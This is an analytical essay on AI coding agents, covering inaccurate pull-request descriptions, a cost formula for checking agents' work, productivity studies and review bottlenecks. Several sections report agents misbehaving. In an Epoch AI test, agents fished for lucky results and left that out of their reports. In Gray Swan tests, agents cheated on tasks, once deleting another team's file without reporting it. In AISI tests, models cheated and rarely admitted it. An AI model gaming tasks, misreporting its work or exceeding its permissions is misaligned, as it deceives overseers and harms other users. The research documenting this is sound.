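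People merged only 28.3 percent of the badly described pull requests, compared with 80 percent of the others, and those they merged took 55.8 hours on average, against 16 hours for the rest. Both gaps remained when Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but the raw figures overstate them. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 badly described pull requests, and people merged only eight of those. Many of the 234 were probably abandoned drafts, since the researchers advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Without Copilot, the acceptance rates work out at about 62 percent for badly described pull requests and 83 percent for the others.

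The delay depends heavily on a few cases. The study's breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 badly described requests that people merged. Those 112 averaged about 34 hours, against 13 for the other requests in the breakdown. The extra hours are waiting time, so they don't measure how long anyone spent reviewing. Since the study is observational, poor work may have caused both the bad description and the rejection.

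Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, used the same collection of agents' pull requests, from December 2024 to July 2025, and added a comparison with people. For individual commits, they had a model write a message from the diff and measured how similar in meaning the real message was. Agents scored higher than people, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68. For whole pull requests, they compared the description with the messages of the commits inside it, and agents scored slightly lower, at 0.86 against 0.88.

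Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe single steps well but are weaker at summarising the whole. The difference in the second score is small, and that score compares an agent's description with its own commit messages, so it would be high if they all repeated the same false statement. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that similarity may not capture factual correctness. Their results are therefore evidence of how coherent the descriptions are, and don't include an error rate.

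Zhang and colleagues tested whether six open models could catch mismatches automatically, using 52,127 pairs of commit messages and diffs into which they had planted seven kinds of error. On average the models caught 86 percent of the false messages but accepted only 64 percent of the true ones. If the same rates held for pull requests with 1.7 percent mismatches, a model checking a thousand of them would catch about 15 of the 17 bad descriptions and raise some 350 false alarms. Newer models would presumably do better. The models spent the most effort on false statements of a change's purpose, such as the reason for deleting a branch, and caught them less reliably. A model can check a file name directly against the diff, but the purpose often isn't there.

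### Misleading reports without a false sentence

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which a report could mislead without any outright falsehood. The models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

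Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Their working records show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing and for some of the measurements, while Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both reports explained the new methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye judge that the reports "weren't directly untrue" but omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

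A reviewer who checked such a report one sentence at a time might find nothing wrong. To catch the problem, the reviewer can compare the report with the full log, for instance by counting the runs that took place and the runs the report mentions. The same applies when an agent runs an unreliable test five times and reports only the one pass. Epoch AI's test is weak evidence of how common this is, because it covers very few reports on a single research problem, and an agent has more room to present results flatteringly in research than in a routine repair.

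### How often agents cheat

Cheating on a task is related to misreporting it, but an agent can do one without the other. It may take a forbidden shortcut and admit it, or do honest work and describe it wrongly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models.

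Agents differ widely in how often they cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

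The order at the top is uncertain because Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers. A company can use the scores to choose a model, but not to estimate what share of its own pull requests will involve cheating, because its tasks and instructions are different.

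METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), researchers usually rely on human inspection or a model acting as judge to detect cheating, and both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

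Reviewers can't rely on an agent to report its own cheating. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave five models computer-security tasks with clear limits, and all of them broke the rules in some runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates between 7.8 and 14.1 percent over 475 runs per model. When the testers asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models acknowledged it less than half the time. According to AISI, the models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning either, so a reviewer who wants to rule it out has to look at what the agent did.

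## When the time saved survives the checking

Reviewing an agent's work takes hours, which must be subtracted from the time the agent saved. Whether any time is left depends on how long the job would have taken by hand, how likely the agent is to make a mistake, how quickly a person can find the mistake, and how much harm it would do if missed.

### A formula for the saving

The expected saving from giving a job to an agent is

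S = H − A − V − p[d(V)R + (1 − d(V))L]

where everything except the two probabilities is in hours:

- S is the expected saving;
- H is the time a person would need without the agent;
- A is the time a person spends instructing the agent;
- V is the checking time;
- p is the chance that the agent's work contains a consequential error;
- d(V) is the chance that V hours of checking catch the error, if there is one;
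- R is the time it takes to repair an error that somebody catches;
- L is the cost of an escaped error, converted into hours.

The term in square brackets is the average loss per error. Each error causes a loss of R if someone catches it and L if no one does. The formula multiplies the average by p because some jobs contain no error. S is an average over many similar jobs, so a single job can turn out far better or far worse.

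### When to stop checking

One more hour of checking costs an hour. It also raises the chance of catching an error by about d′(V), the slope of d at that point. Catching an error replaces a cost of L with a cost of R, so it is worth L − R, but only in the share p of jobs that contain an error. The best place to stop is where the loss prevented by another hour equals the hour spent:

p d′(V)(L − R) = 1

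(Differentiating S with respect to V and setting the result to zero gives the same equation.) Another hour of checking prevents more than an hour of expected loss before that point and less than an hour after it. This assumes checking has diminishing returns, which is reasonable if reviewers find the obvious errors early.

The numbers here are invented. Suppose the company behind the online shop wants its settlement program rewritten. An engineer would need 80 hours to do it by hand (H) and spends 2 hours instructing an agent (A). The agent has a 30 percent chance of making a consequential error (p = 0.3). The error takes 4 hours to repair if somebody catches it (R), and 200 hours of correcting invoices and calling clients if nobody does (L). The chance of catching it in V hours of checking is d(V) = 1 − e^(−V/5), so five hours of checking catch it 63 percent of the time, ten hours 86 percent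 and fifteen hours 95 percent.

The slope of this curve is e^(−V/5)/5, so the stopping rule becomes 0.3 × 196 × e^(−V/5)/5 = 1, which gives V = 5 ln 11.76, or about 12.3 hours. That much checking cuts the expected time lost to errors from 60 hours to about 6 and leaves a saving of about 59.5 hours. The table shows how the result changes when one or two of the inputs change. Each row uses the best checking time for its case, except the row with no checking.

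| Case | Checking time (hours) | Chance of catching an error | Expected saving (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example as described | 12.3 | 91% | 59.5 |
| Nobody checks | 0 | 0% | 18 |
| An escaped error costs only 20 hours | 0 | 0% | 72 |
| Checking is eight times slower (40 in place of 5) | 15.4 | 32% | 21.4 |
| Repair means redoing the whole job (R = 80) | 9.9 | 86% | 39.1 |
| The agent errs a tenth as often (p = 0.03) | 0.8 | 15% | 72.1 |
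| The agent errs half as often, but its errors take twice as long to find | 10.8 | 66% | 56.6 |

When an escaped error wastes only 20 hours, no amount of checking saves time overall, because even at the start checking prevents only 0.96 hours of expected loss per hour spent. When checking is eight times slower, the reviewer works longer than before, misses two-thirds of the errors, and saves a net 3.4 hours compared with no checking.

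An agent that errs a tenth as often saves another 12.6 hours, nearly all of it checking time. An error still escapes review in about 2.6 percent of jobs with either agent, because the reviewer checks the better agent's work less. With this detection curve, escaped errors become rarer only once the agent is so reliable that even a little checking takes more time than it saves.

Better agents may also make errors that are harder to find. METR (2026) argued in January that an AI that needed half as many human interventions would probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention would take more labour. In the last row of the table, this outweighs the benefit of the lower error rate.

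Nobody knows p or L precisely, but moderate errors in guessing them do little harm. If the engineer guesses that p is 0.1 when it is 0.3, they check for 6.8 hours instead of 12.3, and the saving falls from 59.5 hours to 55. A guess ten times too low leaves a saving of only 26 hours.

### When the checker's costs differ from the firm's

The formula treats the firm as one person who does the checking and bears the losses. In practice, an engineer spends time checking, while other people bear most of the losses from a missed error. If an error that loses the firm 200 hours loses the engineer only 20, the engineer's best choice is not to check. The firm then saves 18 hours instead of 59.5, even though nobody has been careless or misjudged the agent.

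*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict with a more general model. In the model, a worker chooses how much work to delegate and how hard to check it, and the employer judges only the outcome. The worker's payoff is linear in the amount delegated, so the best choice is normally to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny difference in checking ability can therefore lead one worker to delegate a job that a nearly identical colleague does by hand. Workers who are good at checking become more valuable to the employer, while some who are bad at it become less valuable than they were before AI, because they delegate work and miss the errors in it.

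Huang and colleagues also show that a better AI can lower the quality of some workers' output by leading them to delegate too much. These are mathematical results about rational workers, illustrated with real data. They show how checking could collapse without laziness or bias, but not how often it does.

### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is that an engineer who rewrites the settlement program by hand may also get it wrong. If there is a 10 percent chance of an error that loses 200 hours, the expected time for the job by hand is 100 hours, and the agent saves about 79.5 hours rather than 59.5. A firm that compares an agent's error rate with perfection will therefore check too much or refuse work that it should accept.

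The formula also allows for only one error. If there may be several, p can stand for their expected number, provided that their total harm is the sum of the harm each would do alone and that finding one doesn't change the chance of finding the next. Either condition can fail, because two small errors may be harmless alone but serious together, and a reviewer who finds one bad mistake usually looks harder for others. The formula also leaves out false alarms, although investigating a fault that doesn't exist can take hours.

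The formula leaves out the time spent waiting for the agent. That is right if the engineer does other useful work in the meantime, but not if they watch the screen or lose their place by switching between jobs. Delay also matters when customers are waiting for the repair.

Finally, writing code by hand teaches an engineer how it works. Someone who wrote the settlement program can check next year's changes to it much faster than someone who only approved it. An agent that saves 59.5 hours today may therefore make later checks slower, and the table shows how much time slow checking can take.

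### Whether checking is easier than doing

Much of the enthusiasm for agents rests on the belief that checking an answer is easier than producing one. This is true of a completed sudoku. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work), give protein structures and mathematical proofs as examples of answers that people can verify without understanding how the AI found them. Some software work is also easy to check. If a test order had two delivery charges before a repair and has one after it, a reviewer can confirm in a few minutes that that particular fault is gone.

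Other checks require doing much of the job again. Alves had to catalogue the old rules by hand to find out what Claude Code had left out of the shopping-mall system, which is the kind of work an agent is supposed to save. Inspecting code at the rates Fagan recorded for operating-system code could easily take longer than writing it did.

The same job can require both kinds of check. For the settlement program, comparing this year's invoices with last year's is quick, while confirming that no other company's system depends on an odd field in the output may take weeks. A reviewer who does only the comparison may think that checking the job is easy.

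An agent can still save time when checking is hard, if the job is large enough. In the worked example, instructing, checking and the expected time lost to errors add up to about 20.5 hours. If a job with the same risks took 15 hours by hand, using the agent would lose 5.5 hours. Small changes to dangerous code are therefore poor candidates for agents, unless a firm has a quick way to check them.

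If no check would work, the agent has to be reliable enough for people to use its output unchecked. METR estimates that some tasks where reliability is critical and verification is poor need a success rate of at least 98 percent before they are worth automating. The formula gives a similar figure if an escaped error in the 80-hour job uses up 4,000 hours, because S is then positive only if p is below about 2 percent.

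Current agents don't seem that reliable across ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own operations. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### The argument that checking is the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues extend the trade-off from a single job to the whole economy by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification, in their model, equals the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the result is good, divided by the expert's experience. That time can range from milliseconds for some errors caught by a compiler to years for a bad investment. Experience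 lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome without waiting for it.

A firm can safely automate a task only if AI does it for less than a person's wage and a person can verify the result for less than the firm is willing to spend. As computing power grows, more tasks meet the first condition. Verification depends on human hours and on experience that takes years to build, so the number of tasks AI can do grows faster than the number people can affordably check. Catalini and colleagues conclude that the scarce input is now the capacity to verify work rather than the ability to do it. They expect the shortage to worsen because experts acquire their judgment by doing the routine work that AI takes over.

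Firms can still carry out tasks without verifying them. In a footnote, Catalini and colleagues show that a firm does best to spend on verification until another dollar prevents only a dollar of loss, which is the same logic as the rule for a single job. But the firm counts only losses that it has to pay for. If the shop's clients bear the cost of wrong invoices and never claim it back, L is small for the shop even when it is large for the clients, and the shop will check too little. This part of the argument is convincing, and it would hold even if verification were cheap.

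The claim about scarcity is less secure, partly because of how the paper defines its terms. Once a check becomes measurable, for example through a test that passes or fails, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution. Human verification then includes only the checks nobody has automated yet, so it is bound to look resistant to automation. But when an engineer replaces three hours of manual comparison with a test that runs in a minute, checking takes less time, even if the paper counts the test as execution.

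The model also multiplies the wage by the whole time an error takes to show, on the grounds that the expert remains responsible throughout. For the Swiss rounding branch, however, an engineer could add a line to the log in an hour and do other work during the year of waiting. The wait would only delay the benefit of deleting the code.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that checking a chain of AI steps takes a fixed amount of effort, however many steps it contains. In their example, a data scientist has an AI fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, then checks only the report, so including the data-fetching step adds no checking. If so, each hour of checking covers more work as chains get longer.

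The cost of checking may stay constant as an agent takes on more steps if the result is a report whose final figures somebody can compare with a trusted total. This is doubtful for code, because more steps usually mean a longer diff and more claims about it from the agent. Demirer and colleagues recognise that a longer chain of steps is more likely to fail somewhere. They find that AI-executed steps tend to occur next to each other in occupations, as their theory predicts, but this doesn't show that the cost of checking stays constant.

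Practitioners raise other objections. Ray (2026), in *Verification Is the Next Bottleneck in AI-Assisted Development*, reports that one chief technology officer sees the real constraint as understanding what customers need, and fears that a team with agents will build the wrong ten things faster. Ray replies that a firm building the right things must still confirm that they work, which is correct but doesn't establish which constraint limits the firm first. Others suggest hiring more reviewers, and Ray answers that experienced ones are too scarce. Ray also replies to those who expect agents to write their own tests, arguing that these tests can share the agent's misunderstandings. Ray sells verification tools and so has an interest in both of these answers, though Catalini and colleagues also make the point about tests.

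Their paper does not measure the cost of verification. Its central prediction is plausible for work like the settlement program, where a person has to know the business to spot an error, but weak where a firm can build a reliable automatic check. In the paper's model, a firm should also spend less on checking as agents come to follow human intentions more closely.

### METR's experiments, from slowdown to probable speedup

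Figures for the time saved by AI can be measured, estimated or perceived. A measured saving compares recorded times for work done under different conditions. For an estimated saving, a person or a model uses the record of work done with AI to estimate how long it would have taken without AI. A perceived saving is the time people believe they saved. METR has published all three kinds, and the figures differ widely.

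The best-known measurement is now dated because it tested AI tools from early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks on large public codebases that they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

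Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 39 percent. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economics experts who didn't take part had predicted a cut of 39 percent, and machine learning experts who didn't take part had predicted 38 percent.

Screen recordings show that programmers with access to AI spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4 percent waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. On a task that took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, 9 percent is about 11 minutes, so checking can explain only part of the 19-minute slowdown.

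The formula's H was small because the tasks averaged two hours and the programmers knew the code well, so there was little time to save. Becker and colleagues found that the slowdown was greater on tasks the programmers knew better, and said their results were consistent with large speedups on new projects or in unfamiliar code. The study also counted only the programmer's own time, including any spent on changes after review. It left out the hours of the colleagues who reviewed the work and the later consequences of any errors that review missed.

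METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first experiment took 18 percent less time with AI, with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The newcomers took 4 percent less time, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both ranges include the possibility of no effect.

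METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much time AI saves. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour probably deterred others. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, which are the tasks where AI saves the most time. People who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

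The newest measurement avoids the problem of task selection by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, gave participants eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster. Each participant was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result, a speedup of 1.8 times.

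Everyone in the pilot worked with AI, so this gain comes from using a better model. The task also suits agents unusually well, because a participant can check much of the result by running the program and timing it. The saving might be much smaller on a job like the settlement program, where the reviewer would have to answer the same questions about the business even if the agent worked faster.

### Estimated savings

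Experiments that require people to work without AI are becoming expensive and unpopular, so researchers increasingly estimate how long the work would have taken without it. One METR researcher collected 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff in January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

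The researcher calls these figures a soft upper bound. The model's time estimates for 34 tasks were usually longer than people's estimates for the same tasks, and it tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. The staff also chose which work to give the agent. Someone who codes for four hours at four times the normal speed, then spends four hours in meetings, is only 2.5 times as fast overall.

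Another reason to doubt that such savings survive checking is that the study counted a person as working with AI only in ten-minute periods when they typed at least one message to it. If an engineer spent the next half hour reading the diff without messaging the AI, or a colleague spent an afternoon reviewing it, none of that time counted. The estimate therefore includes most of A but may miss much of V.

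Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 main contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Language models acting as judges estimated that, in the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of the days on which someone contributed included work that would have taken an engineer over 24 hours without AI, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates too as upper bounds, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

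The formula overstates the saving on work that people wouldn't otherwise have done, since H is a real saving only if somebody would have spent those hours. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks", in which AI speeds up new work far more than it increases the value produced. Suppose an agent builds a dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand, and the team thinks it is worth ten hours of effort. If errors do little harm, as in the table's third row, instructions and expected errors take up eight hours, and the formula gives a saving of 72. The real gain is two hours, which is the ten the dashboard is worth minus those eight.

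Similar reasoning lowers some large headline figures. In May, METR (2026) examined an estimate that people complete tasks in 80 percent less time when they use Claude. Under a standard economic assumption, that saving would raise total output by only around 17 percent. METR thinks even that is probably too high, because the estimate covers the requests people brought to Claude, which may not represent the rest of their work.

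In July, METR (2026) started instead from the amount of code, which had increased eightfold at Anthropic. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, one common model implies that their total output rose to 8^0.5, or 2.83, times its earlier level. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good as it was before 2025. Reviewers still have to check whether that is true, so the 2.83-fold increase cannot count as a saving that remains after checking.

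### Perceived savings

People's own estimates are the easiest figures to collect. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made their work three times faster. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question.

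The gap makes sense if people spend some of the time they save on work that matters less. Because of this gap, a manager who asks staff how much faster they are will get a higher number than one who asks how much more they have achieved. Respondents can answer either question without subtracting the time other people spent checking their work.

The sample was not representative. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the programmers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their speed. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

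## What happens to review when agents multiply the code

Most measurements of the time AI saves end when the author finishes a change. A colleague then has to review it, and may have a dozen others waiting. Once agents increase the number of changes across a whole firm, the effort each review takes matters less than whether the people who know the code can keep up with all of them.

### Why delay grows faster than load

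Suppose the team that reviews the online shop's code can examine ten changes a day on average. Changes arrive at random times, and some take much longer to review than others. The simplest model of such a queue treats the team as one reviewer who takes changes in order. The average time from submission to approval is then

W = 1/(c − a)

where W is in days, c is the number of changes the team can review in a day, and a is the number that arrive. With eight arrivals a day, W is 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. With 9.5 arrivals it is 1/(10 − 9.5), or two days. The load has risen by 19 percent and the delay has quadrupled. The number of changes open at any moment, which is a × W, has gone from 4 to 19.

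This happens because a team can't save unused hours for a busier day. If six changes arrive on Monday and fourteen on Tuesday, Monday's spare time is lost and a backlog forms on Tuesday. At an average of eight arrivals a day, the team has a fifth of its capacity free to clear that backlog. At 9.5 it has only a twentieth, so one busy day causes delays for much longer. At eleven, the backlog grows by an average of one change a day.

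Harder changes lengthen the delay, as more numerous ones do. If eight changes still arrive each day but each takes longer to review, so that the team can review only 8.5 a day, the average delay also rises to two days.

Real teams respond when the review queue grows. They may work longer, add reviewers, read less carefully or let some changes through unread. If twelve changes arrive each day and a third of them skip human review, the other eight take half a day, as before. A short wait therefore doesn't show that review is healthy unless one also knows how many changes people are reading.

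### Slower approvals at 655 firms

The broadest evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by two Harvard economists, Chen and Stratton (2026). Its data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and combine coding activity, tickets, calendars, staff records and AI tool use. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the version of 14 November covers 445 million events involving 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026.

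Firms adopted coding agents at different times, partly because security and legal approval took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compare the changes at each firm after adoption with the changes over the same period at firms that had not adopted. This method, a staggered difference-in-differences design, removes trends that affect every firm. It is valid only if the adopters would otherwise have changed as the other firms did, which would not be true if, for example, firms tended to buy agents just as they began a big new product.

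Woodruff gives these results for the adoption of agents:

| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Tickets resolved (finished work) | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Duration of active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% (estimate) |
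| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% (estimate) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Firms responded to the extra changes by moving people from coding to review. The median Google developer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing a decade ago, and a 43.4 percent rise in review labour from that level would add a little over an hour a week. But pull requests also rose by 35.7 percent, so if the two estimates are comparable, labour per pull request rose by about 6 percent. Most of the added time in active review was therefore probably time when the author or reviewer was busy with something else.

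People who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews. Woodruff contrasts this with 17.2 percent for a reviewer chosen at random, but the two figures add up to 100, so the second may be the share of reviews by people new to the code. Woodruff concludes that a firm can't fix the shortage by hiring, because review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system. That is probably right for the first few weeks after a hire but less certain over a longer period, since code authors at Microsoft judged twice as many comments useful by a reviewer's third encounter with the code as at the first.

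Jellyfish provided the data and checked the manuscript for confidential information, but otherwise had no say over its contents. A Stripe fellowship, a Harvard programme and Schmidt Sciences funded the study. As Woodruff points out, firms that pay for engineering analytics are presumably more disciplined than most, so review may hold up less well at other firms.

The estimates have also changed considerably between versions. The preliminary version that Jellyfish announced covered 500 companies and 100,000 engineers, and showed no significant increase in features shipped. The 4 August version covered 718 firms, with data to March 2026. It estimated a 23 percent rise in pull requests and ruled out a rise of more than 12 percent in finished work. The November estimate of 13.7 percent is above that limit. The November version has five more months of data and a different set of firms, so better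 agents may explain the increase, but the exact size of any of these effects doesn't deserve much weight.

### How much of the extra code becomes finished work

Pull requests rose more than twice as much as finished work. Woodruff attributes this to reviewers catching bad changes and sending them back, so the bottleneck is "the control doing its job". Chen and Stratton's August version supports this up to a point, because a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents. But a change that is sent back and repaired still gets finished. A longer wait doesn't reduce output by itself either, because as long as the queue isn't growing, changes are completed as fast as they arrive. Some changes must therefore have been abandoned or still be in the backlog, or engineers must now need more pull requests to finish each ticket. The August version found no sign that tickets had become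 larger, at least when a model predicted how long each would take.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, found a similar loss between writing and release. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but the number of projects by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* These figures slightly overstate the contrast, because the 180 percent includes agents that work unattended, and the researchers didn't calculate those agents' effect on releases. The fairer comparison is probably with the 140 percent for the other tools combined. New apps also became more common in four app stores, without a corresponding rise in downloads or reviews.

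Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the loss to the human steps that follow coding, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At one or above, output could keep growing with more AI alone. To see what 0.25 implies, suppose the two have equal weight. In the standard formula, output is then

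Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A and H are the amounts of AI and human effort compared with today, and the exponent comes from 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If A doubles while H stays at 1, output rises by 21 percent. If A grows without limit, output rises by only 26 percent. The equal weights are invented, but any other weights would also give a ceiling, and only more human effort, or human effort that achieves more per hour, can raise it.

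In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then also levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent, to 2.8 times the level in the first case. These percentages depend on the model, and nobody has yet observed a firm in which review sped up that much. Woodruff worries about how managers will respond to the larger figure. They could speed up review with smaller changes and better tests, or they could let more changes through automatically. Either would reduce the approval times shown on a dashboard.

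Faster review may also attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Tunc, 2026) studied public codebases after GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in 2025. Maintainers at first received many more pull requests and had more reviewing to do. Contributions from people later declined, but the increase in pull requests from bots persisted. Review became faster for people's pull requests and slower for those from bots. In the queue formula, c rose for people's pull requests, but a rose as well.

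Vendors' own data suggest that work is held up after coding, but don't always identify review as the cause. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, cites CircleCI data on 28 million workflows, which are automated runs that build and test code. The data show heavy activity on engineers' working copies but flat or declining throughput on the official code. CircleCI sells the service that runs these workflows, and its data don't show whether the delay comes from slow reviewers, slow tests or pending product decisions. In June 2026 Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said verification, code review and security had replaced coding as the bottlenecks on her team.

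### A firm that doubled its pull requests

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied one mid-sized software company in much more detail. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company set no limit on spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and took no part in the analysis.

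The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of that increase came from AI, the study compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. By this estimate, output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as use accumulated. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the data can't show whether AI caused it. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14 and 18 percent, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

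Adoption raised output by 44 percent in repositories (separately stored collections of code) created since 2022, and by 12 percent in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. The firm's oldest code dates from 2012. Older code may require more of the code archaeology that agents do badly, but the newer repositories also use more modern languages, and He and colleagues can't separate the two explanations.

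Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the additional pull requests contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes. The firm's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle, and they were longer.

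The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a substantive review, in which a person writes at least one comment, fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19 to 84 percent, though this does not measure how many errors the tools find. Because the total number of pull requests tripled, people reviewed a smaller share but a larger number. The table applies these percentages to every 100 pull requests before the surge and the corresponding 310 after it.

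| What people did | Before, out of 100 | After, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review the change | 11 | 99 |

People commented on two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, as often happened at Google, but it is hard to believe that all of them did with twice the load.

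The waiting times followed the pattern of the queue in which a third of changes skip review. In 2025, the time from first commit to merge rose to at least 66 hours for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests, then fell in early 2026. For the slowest tenth of those with a substantive review, that minimum peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The firm had recovered its overall speed by sending fewer changes through careful review.

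### Why review grew heavier in one study and thinner in the other

The two studies seem to contradict each other. Woodruff had argued that most teams faced with large amounts of AI code turn review into a formality. Two days later, he withdrew the claim because the typical firm in the larger study, by Chen and Stratton, had responded by "reading harder".

Much of the difference comes from how fast the load grew. At Chen and Stratton's firms, pull requests rose by 36 percent and review labour by 43 percent, so reviewers had slightly more time for each one. At He and colleagues' firm, pull requests more than tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half, leaving half as many reviewers per pull request. A firm can absorb a moderate increase by reassigning people, but not a tripling, because the number of people who know its code can't triple within a year.

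The studies also measure different things. Chen and Stratton report how long approval took and how many comments each change received. Changes that go through without waiting for a person can lower the average delay even as the changes that people do examine wait longer. The firm that He and colleagues studied would seem to review more heavily on some of these measures. Developers' pull requests there received more human comments on average after the target was announced, even though a smaller share received any. Compared with others of similar size by the same author in the same month, pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review and received 9 percent more comments, but went through no more rounds of revision.

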